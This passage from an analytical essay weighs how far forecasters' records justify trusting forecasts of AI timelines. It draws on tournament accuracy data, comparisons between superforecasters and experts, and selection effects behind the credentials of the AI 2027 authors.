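| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

Expertise clearly helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons, and the specialists were not just raising false alarms. It made no significant difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts looked further ahead. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how reliably people gave higher probabilities to the changes that happened than to those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons grew with the time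 horizon, and they scored 0.97 against the others' 0.89 on the hardest task, the 25-year forecasts. The score on the easiest border task, forecasting five years ahead, was 0.86, so the subject mattered more than the time horizon.

Many forecasters also failed to raise their probabilities enough as the period got longer. If a country has the same 20% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, it has a 36% chance over ten years and 67% over 25. Forecasters who started at 10% or more mostly ended up below what this calculation implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it.

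Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. It included only 15 nuclear specialists, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so a different decision by one government would have altered the scores. The researchers also chose topics that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

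The nuclear war question shows how fragile such a lead can be. In 1997 the specialists gave war within ten years an average chance of 5%, and the others 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had a nuclear war broken out in that decade, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Forecasters can rank at the top because they dismissed a disaster that happened not to occur. Luck could also explain why some people have so far done well by expecting AI progress to be slow, or badly by expecting it to be fast.

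Combining forecasts helped most at 25 years. Over ten years, no individual beat a statistical combination of everyone's answers that gave extra weight to what different people separately knew. This is a reason to prefer a date based on forecasts from more than one well-ranked person. The AI Futures Project publishes several people's estimates, although those people discuss them with each other all the time.

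Progress in AI is like nuclear proliferation in some ways, because both depend on physical resources that outsiders can partly track, such as enriched uranium or data centres, and on a few organisations whose intentions are fairly clear. How governments and voters respond to AI is more like the border questions, on which knowing the subject did not help. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also more accurate about the technology than about the politics. The comparison with proliferation is limited, though, because nuclear programmes take decades and forecasters in 1988 already had several nuclear powers as examples.

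The forecasters who showed long-range skill in the study by Tetlock and colleagues were also specialists in the subject. None of them were selected for winning tournaments, so the study does not directly test a record like Lifland's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer, because Superforecasters and AI specialists answered the same AI questions.

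## Superforecasters and AI specialists on the same AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the LEAP panel, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters who had been accurate on shorter-range questions in contests held by the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the firm Good Judgment. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, biological weapons or threats to humanity in general. Between June and October they worked through 172 questions, some to be resolved within three years and others as late as 2100.

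According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams over four stages. The institute gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Outcomes in 2100 can't be known in time to award prizes, so for long-run questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for closely predicting what another capable group will forecast. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

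### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. Four concerned tests of AI ability, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI did | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
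| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Lifland's 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also wrong. QuALITY consists of questions about long passages of text. The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four tests, but the experts did badly too. If these had been plain yes/no forecasts, the experts' figures would earn an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25 (lower is better).

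Both groups underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters came closer on both questions because they expected less change, the same tendency that made their AI forecasts less accurate.

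The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports as its first finding that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

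Individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

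That last result gives some support to the AI Futures Project's forecast dates, which rely heavily on extending trends. It gives less support to the argument from credentials, because extending a trend doesn't require insider experience or a forecasting record.

### Accuracy now and opinions about 2100

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was related to their long-run forecasts. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

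This is a problem for anyone who cites a tournament ranking to support an opinion on AI risk. It weakens Alexander's appeal to Lifland's 35% as a star forecaster's estimate, and it equally weakens the argument that AI is probably safe because superforecasters think so.

But forecasting skill may still be useful for distant questions despite a correlation near zero, partly because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. Suppose that skill explains a quarter of the differences between people's scores, and that the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.3. Luck would then shrink the measured correlation to 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so a real and fairly important relationship could show up as a correlation near zero.

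The short-run questions may also have been the wrong ones. Most of the 38 had nothing to do with AI, and there is no obvious reason why someone who was right about the price of hydrogen should be right about superintelligence. The AI questions didn't divide people usefully either. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the same tournament, reports significantly more agreement about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. If an optimist and a pessimist expect much the same things by 2025, we can't use the results to judge which of them is right about 2100.

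There is reason to think that better-chosen AI questions would be informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the LEAP panel in spring 2026 put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. These estimates tie the long-run risk to the speed of AI progress, which people can observe over the next few years. A forecaster who reliably predicts that speed would therefore help in estimating the risk, though other questions would remain.

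The institute's test was also about risk, while the AI Futures Project is best known for forecasting dates. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tested dates more directly. Around the start of 2025, it collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, most of whom found it through the site's newsletter and posts on X. They were mostly junior people working in AI, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

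Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares forecasters' median predictions with what happened.

| Question | Score or value when the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
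| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did much better on the tests than either group in the 2022 tournament. They had an easier job because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and OpenAI's o3 model had already pushed some of the scores up sharply while the survey was open. The results show that it was possible at the start of 2025 to see roughly where the tests were going, but not that AI enthusiasts are better forecasters than superforecasters, since no group of superforecasters answered the same questions. Revenue was much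 harder to predict. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that even a current figure and the fastest commonly assumed growth would have given only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. So a year of accurate forecasts by people who follow AI closely did not favour short timelines over long ones. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil are an example. Erdil expected AGI to take decades largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, so he could predict every benchmark correctly without changing his mind.

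### How far apart the two groups are now

In 2022 the superforecasters and the AI specialists disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. Both groups forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI specialists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and the specialists gave a 9% chance.

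Only nine specialists answered the first question, and only five answered the second. Hadshar also found that the answers depended a great deal on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the economy as much as this would. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a higher chance, 20.5%, that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The AI specialists' answers differed even more, from 46% by 2050 in the tournament to 20% by 2070 in the survey. With swings this large, the gap between the groups is not a precise measure of their disagreement.

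Over months of discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the first question fell by 38%, while the spread of the specialists' dates grew by 35%. Convergence can mean that people have learned from each other, or that they would rather not stand out.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated the comparison through LEAP, with a larger panel and a different mix of experts. One early round included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the first three rounds and found no significant difference between experts and superforecasters in 69% of the forecasts where one answer clearly meant faster progress. The superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Some differences were large. The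 median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. Drug discovery was the exception, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved medicines by 2040 and experts expected only 25%.

By the spring of 2026 the gap had mostly closed. The institute asked 264 people who had answered the first round to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 again, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is something like the rise of humans. The superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase in the experts' average, which had gone from 7.86 to 8.06. On some questions the superforecasters now gave higher or earlier forecasts than the experts. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths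 or $100 billion of damage by 2050, against the experts' 62%. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030.

The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, whereas in 2022 the experts' median had been earlier. The definition was demanding. It required a commercial AI that does at least 90% of the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The three-year difference hardly matters, because the typical expert put the middle half of their probability between 2039 and 2065.

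Both dates also make AGI sound closer than the full forecasts imply, because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute first asked for the probability of that agreement, and the median answer was 80%. The typical expert therefore gives AGI a 50% chance by the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That date is in the late 2050s, about halfway between the expert's conditional 50% date of 2050 and 75% date of 2065. The forecasts are also for when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends that the institute ask directly about AI progress alongside such questions, so that readers can separate forecasters' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

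### LEAP forecasts that have met reality

Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong, nearly all by underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

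The panel did no better on coding. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three of them, though no single model had solved more than one. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looked, but the best score still reached the median forecast for 2030 within weeks.

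The spring 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon also became outdated quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the 80% horizon was an hour and a half, and all three groups expected it to be between three and four hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at three hours and six minutes.

Superforecasters have even underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a LEAP round published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters but not clearly surpassed them. Good Judgment,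 which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, thinks an early win for AI would mean little because the human score is old, many of the questions are about weather, sport and share prices, and so many systems take the test that one may eventually win by luck. Some of the superforecasters who predicted an early date made the same points.

Todd collected the results up to October 2026, including his own forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel.

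| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
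| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He had predicted faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but he still underestimated it. He may have missed by less on FrontierMath than he says, because Murphy and colleagues list the dates for that question as the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his 32% was for the start of 2026, it was eight points too low. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He did better than most on the time horizon, with a forecast of six hours.

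Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better after that. The forecasters who were wrong about Cybench seem to have made a similar mistake, since many of them reasoned about how hard the test was instead of extending its trend.

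The lesson is similar to that of the 2022 tournament, where extending a trend was hard to beat. Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, and they have good reason to be suspicious of claims about exponential growth. But in AI, this suspicion has made their forecasts less accurate several years in a row.

### The case for ignoring superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, drew a blunt conclusion from results like these. He argued in an online discussion that the views of superforecasters on AI and its risks should prompt "basically no update", meaning that learning them should hardly change anyone's mind. He began with the reasons for deferring to anyone at all, and found four:

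- They have a visibly good record in exactly the subject at hand, because people who are sensible about their own field often have strange views about others.
- Their field selects strongly for correct beliefs. Mathematics does, because others can check a proof, and philosophy and sociology do so much less.
- They keep making clear, correct arguments about the subject that change your mind, so that you can trust their conclusions even when you can't follow every step.
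- They are much cleverer than you and are probably being honest.

Larsen thought superforecasters failed all four tests. He cited their record of repeatedly underestimating AI benchmark results. He added that the leading names he recognised in the AI Digest's survey for 2025 were specialists in AI risk, though he admitted that the names he recognised were a biased sample. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, is one such specialist, but Peter Wildeford, who came 14th, is better known as a top forecaster. Larsen also thought that becoming a superforecaster was far less demanding than becoming a mathematician. The superforecasters he had talked to were smart and reasonable but did not know much about AI, and they relied on arguments such as the rarity of extinctions caused by new technology. He would defer to their general intelligence no more than to that of somebody with a perfect score on the SAT,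 the American college entrance exam.

Lifland joined in with part of a comment he had written in March 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out. He thought people in the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money and effort into forecasting, often overrated superforecasters. In his view, the title selects for some intelligence, open-mindedness and intuitive sense, but only among the few people who bother to make a hundred forecasts on Good Judgment Open. He guessed that between 30% and 60% of full-time AI safety staff would earn the title if they put in the time.

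Lifland also disputed the common view that superforecasters are better at any question that can eventually be settled. Deciding whether to fund an organisation is in effect forecasting what it will do with the money, and he expected an experienced grantmaker to do this better than a superforecaster. Choosing the best move in a chess game is also a forecast, and nobody would ask a superforecaster to make it. He thought the answer depends on how specialised and complicated the subject is. He put geopolitics at one end of a range and chess at the other, and said it was very unclear to him where long-term AI forecasts belong.

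Others in the discussion were harsher. A former Metaculus employee had often asked professional forecasters about AGI and found that they had almost no awareness of the arguments for expecting it to transform the world, and no interest in them. But another participant had already suggested that such forecasters may just disagree with the arguments, and a third linked to 17 superforecasters' reviews of a long report on the dangers of power-seeking AI. Those superforecasters had read at least one set of the arguments and could still have been unconvinced.

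### The replies

The first point in the most careful reply to Larsen was that there are no proven experts to turn to instead. How AI will affect the world depends on regulation and on how quickly businesses adopt it as well as on the technology, and nobody has a record that covers all of these. The AI Digest's survey partly supports this, since forecasters who understood the technology well underestimated revenue by a factor of two and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. The reply's next point was that when a subject is hard to verify, that is as much a reason to trust your own reasoning less as it is to trust outsiders less. Several fairly independent opinions combined will probably be more accurate than one person's, even a specialist's.

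The reply also called Larsen's argument somewhat circular, because he judges superforecasters by how well they reason about AI and judges that reasoning by his own views, which they dispute. Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs, but did not accept that this made his argument circular. He said that people can legitimately consider whether someone's arguments are correct when deciding whether to defer to them, and can only check this with their own judgement. He did not object to starting from past cases, but thought superforecasters had chosen the wrong ones, because AI that is cleverer than people resembles a new species more than a new technology.

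The objection weakens Larsen's third ground, because a reader who finds the superforecasters' arguments better than his will reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. It does not affect his first ground, since AI's benchmark scores do not depend on anyone's views about superintelligence. Larsen's case is therefore only as strong as the scored record, which covers test results and revenue, subjects far removed from extinction or even AGI.

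The critic accepted that the record should move people away from superforecasters and towards those who had been more right, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. But he wished someone would work out mathematically how far it should move them.

In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists gave the four AI outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability, on average, as the superforecasters did. As a rough estimate, a reader who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should now trust the specialists about 2.5 times as much if the four results were one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. If they were four separate surprises, the ratios multiply, and the reader should trust the specialists about 65 times as much (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). The first figure is probably nearer the truth, because much the same advances in language models lay behind all four results.

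The same weights can be applied to the question about Bostrom and AGI by 2030, where the superforecasters said 1% and the specialists 9%. Equal trust gives 5%. Trusting the specialists 2.5 times as much gives about 7%, and trusting them 65 times as much gives just under 9%. However badly the superforecasters did, shifting trust to the specialists in the same tournament can't raise a reader's estimate above 9%. The AI Futures Project's authors go much higher, giving a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The figures from 2022 are old, and five people are a very small sample, but newer forecasts support the same conclusion, since the LEAP experts' dates are no closer to the project's than the superforecasters' are. A reader who accepts the project's dates therefore needs a reason to trust the project beyond the general failure of superforecasters.

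### Larsen's tests and his own colleagues

Larsen's argument is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which introduces Lifland by his place in a general forecasting ranking. If a strong record on geopolitics should prompt basically no update about AI, neither should Lifland's first place on INFER, which he earned mostly on other subjects. Lifland's comment suggests that he would not object much, since he guesses that a good share of the people who work on AI safety could have earned a similar reputation.

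His history also supports the idea that general forecasting skill transfers poorly to AI. In 2022, while he was first on INFER, he expected the Olympiad gold medal more than twenty years too late. The superforecasters in the tournament made the same mistake for much the same reason. But he corrected most of the error within the year, which is more impressive. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have likewise changed their minds faster than the experts. Tournaments give people a lot of practice in revising forecasts when the news changes, and this habit may be the part of the skill that carries over best. It makes forecasters less wrong over time, but it helps much less with predicting events years ahead.

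Larsen's first test is a good record in exactly the subject at hand, which here means forecasts about AI. For Lifland, the relevant evidence is the two AI contests, which were his worst, and whatever he has forecast about AI since. For Kokotajlo, it is his 2021 essay, which is much closer than any ranking to a record on the right subject, although it is one essay and nobody scored its predictions as events unfolded. On this test Kokotajlo is the stronger forecaster, and the project's most easily verified credential is its less relevant one.

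The test is still hard to pass in full. The AI Digest's survey is the closest thing to a large contest on the project's own subject, and people with short and long timelines did equally well on it. A good score there would be a reason to believe what Lifland or Kokotajlo expects of next year's models, but it would be little evidence about the step from those models to AGI, which is what they and their critics among the specialists disagree about.

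## How the experts were selected

Kokotajlo and Lifland are not a random sample of people who know a lot about AI. Kokotajlo chose to work at OpenAI, quit publicly, and had written an essay that people remembered because so much of it came true. Lifland did well in forecasting tournaments and then joined a project about imminent AGI. Each of these steps could favour people who expect AGI soon, whether or not they are right, a distortion statisticians call a selection effect.

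### Joining an AI company and leaving it

Optimists about AI are more likely than pessimists to work in the field. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, explains how this can skew forecasts. A person's prediction of when AGI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as a generally optimistic outlook. If optimism draws people into the field, experts will lean towards early dates even when their knowledge gives them no reason to. AI Impacts found that people trying to build AGI predicted it much earlier than other AI researchers did, and estimated that the bias in both groups' predictions was on the order of decades.

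That estimate has held up poorly. AI researchers have since underestimated progress, so adding decades to their dates to correct for optimism would have made their forecasts worse, even though optimists may well be more likely to enter the field.

Companies also select experts when they hire. Astral Codex Ten presents OpenAI's decision to hire Kokotajlo as a sign that the company had noticed his 2021 essay. If so, OpenAI hired him partly for a story that people there already found about right, and a reader who treats the essay and the job as separate credentials counts the essay twice.

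Employees can say little in public, so outsiders hear mostly from executives and from people who have left. People who quit because they think AGI is close and dangerous have more reason to give interviews and testify to legislators than people who quit thinking it is decades away. People are also more likely to repeat a guess that AGI is shockingly near than one that puts it in the next century, as *Even after GPT-4*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out.

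Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues who left OpenAI within about two months of him expected AGI later than he did. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He later said his timelines were five to ten times longer than those people hear at AI parties in San Francisco. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel a month after Karpathy's interview that an AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years off. Both worked more closely on the models than Kokotajlo did, so they were well placed to know if the company's secrets in early 2024 had pointed clearly to 2027.

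Karpathy and Sutskever had both started companies by then and had interests of their own. Progress in 2026 has also fit Kokotajlo's dates better than theirs. But the three left the same company in the same few months with quite different expectations, so having worked there does not favour any particular date.

### The prediction that people remember

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop he had helped organise. The invitation from AI Impacts (2021) asked people to spend two days online in June 2021 writing plausible histories of the future, criticising the implausible parts of each other's stories and revising them. AI Impacts ran two small workshops of this kind, according to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). One commenter on the invitation imagined AI that mass-produces ideologies until zealots crowd out the scientists, neighbours fight small civil wars and society struggles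 to make good chips. The commenter gave no dates, so the story could still come true, but nobody cites it as a successful forecast.

Other people made bold predictions at about the same time. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) looks back on a 2020 Facebook post that put AGI one to three years away. The prediction had some basis, because people kept announcing that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and then someone would find a wording that worked. We know about this failed prediction only because phylliidadev chose to write about it.

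A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a strong forecaster produces a record as good as the 2021 essay's 30% of the time, and an ordinary one 3% of the time. If 10% of scenario writers are strong, then among 1,000 writers the 100 strong ones produce 30 such records and the 900 ordinary ones produce 27. A writer with such a record then has a 30/57, or 53%, chance of being strong. If only 1% of writers are strong, the chance is 9%. Nobody knows the real percentages.

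With the same numbers, at least one of 100 ordinary writers would have such a record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), so luck alone would nearly always produce a famous essay. With ten ordinary writers, the chance falls to 26%. Few people were writing detailed AI scenarios in 2021, which makes luck a less likely explanation for Kokotajlo's record, but no one has counted the blog posts, threads and abandoned drafts that would also have become famous if they had come true.

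Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose five of every 100 new products become big hits. A careful analyst predicts three hits and gets two right. A reckless one predicts thirty and gets four right. The reckless analyst is twice as likely to have predicted any given hit, despite 26 false alarms to the careful analyst's one. Denrell and Fang tested the idea with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts. One celebrated forecaster, Sohn, had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before his success, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

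NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* adds that people who go by intuition are more likely to make such calls, and Kokotajlo has described his essay as almost entirely intuitive. The comparison is imperfect, because the essay made dozens of claims, some of them cautious, such as that chatbots would have no visible effect on economic growth by 2026. He has also published his AGI dates since 2020, including the ones he later revised. But many of the essay's successes depend on a single assumption, that language models would keep improving, so they are closer to one bold prediction than to 19 separate ones.

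Astral Codex Ten also credits Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, with a practical form of successful AI forecasting because his venture fund invested early in Anthropic. It does not mention how the fund's other investments turned out.

### What a fair test would look like

If people choose a forecaster because a forecast came true, that forecast can't also be an unbiased test of the forecaster. A fair test needs a later forecast that played no part in the choice. People who stand out have usually had luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over, so on average their next result is worse than the one that made them famous. This is called regression to the mean, and the made-up numbers illustrate its size.

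| | 10% of writers are strong | 1% of writers are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any given writer's scenario does this well | 6% | 3% |
| Chance that a writer with one such success does as well again | 17% | 5% |
| Chance that the writer is strong after one success | 53% | 9% |
| Chance that the writer is strong after a second success | 92% | 50% |
| Chance that the writer is strong if the second scenario does less well | 45% | 7% |

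A writer with one success should do better next time than the average writer, but will probably not repeat it. A disappointing sequel would therefore be weak evidence against Kokotajlo, while a second success would be strong evidence for him. *AI 2027* is the obvious test because he published it after people had begun to praise the essay.

Tournaments can base the first selection on more evidence. Atanasov and Himmelstein define forecasting skill in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) as consistently strong results across many questions. With enough resources, they would pose 100 or more questions to thousands of people and keep the top 2%. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasters' accuracy in that project correlated at 0.65 from one year to the next, so someone two standard deviations above average one year should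 be about 1.3 above average the next. About 70% of the project's superforecasters kept that status for a second year, according to Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, written by members of the Good Judgment Project, reports that the superforecasters as a group did not fall back towards the average over two years. The researchers had also put them in elite teams, which probably offset some of the decline expected as luck evened out. Even so, a record over many questions is much more likely to hold up in later years than a single success, and Lifland has a record of that kind.

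### Good forecasters outside the project

If strong forecasters in general expected AGI as early as the project does, it would matter little which of them had joined. The best comparison is with Lifland's own forecasting team, Samotsvety, because some of its members have better scores than he does. In September 2022 he asked eleven of them about AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the economy as much as that would. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 32% chance that AGI would arrive within 20 years, with individual answers from 10% to 70%.

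Lifland tried to measure the selection problem. The team had recruited most members for their accuracy, but a few had come through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism. He calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in that movement before they joined. They put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%, and the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group. But they thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the others did, at 77% compared with 73%. With only five people, the differences could be noise, but they look like what one would expect if the movement attracts people who think AGI is both near and dangerous.

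Eight Samotsvety members made new forecasts on 21 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. This time AGI meant an AI that could pass as a highly knowledgeable person under determined questioning. On average, they gave it a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety 2023). The dates by which members gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Kokotajlo's median was then 2027, seven years before the earliest of these dates. The team warned that members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part.

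Samotsvety in turn expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave it a 1% chance by 2030. Hadshar lists the two estimates together but notes that their definitions differ. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Before its release the gap was smaller, with Samotsvety at 32% by 2042 and the superforecasters at 20.5% by 2050. So the more interest a group of good forecasters had taken in AI, the earlier its dates were. Interest could have brought knowledge, or expecting AGI early could have made people interested, and these figures can't separate the two.

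When Lifland drafted what became *AI 2027*, in early 2024, his forecast was the mid-2030s, near the early end of the range his Samotsvety team had given a year before. The project therefore recruited a member whose forecast was earlier than was typical for the group, but not extreme.

### The forecasters the project hired

The project's own supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), contains a second comparison, which puts Lifland's and Nikola Jurkovic's dates for the superhuman coder next to those of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch. The medians, adjusted for factors outside the models, were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

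One of their methods starts from the point when AI matches the best people on the RE-Bench research tasks, and estimates how long it would take to close each remaining gap between that level and a superhuman coder. The table gives the median estimate for each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
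| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or other outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Adding medians gives only a rough total, but it shows that the hired forecasters thought much more work remained. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained why in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. The largest disagreement was about feedback. Companies train models on work that people or automatic tests can check, and if a task takes a person six months, gathering examples and checking the results could take about as long. Schwarz also expected the cost of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while the AI Futures Project used a figure of about fiftyfold.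 He thought unforeseen trouble was most likely to come from getting many AI agents to divide up work and communicate.

The FutureSearch forecasters were not fully independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their models to them in Berkeley, and the forecasters then adopted the project's method and roughly accepted its starting point. One forecaster, Tolga Bilge, was also a member of Samotsvety. Forecasters who had started from scratch might have disagreed by more than three years.

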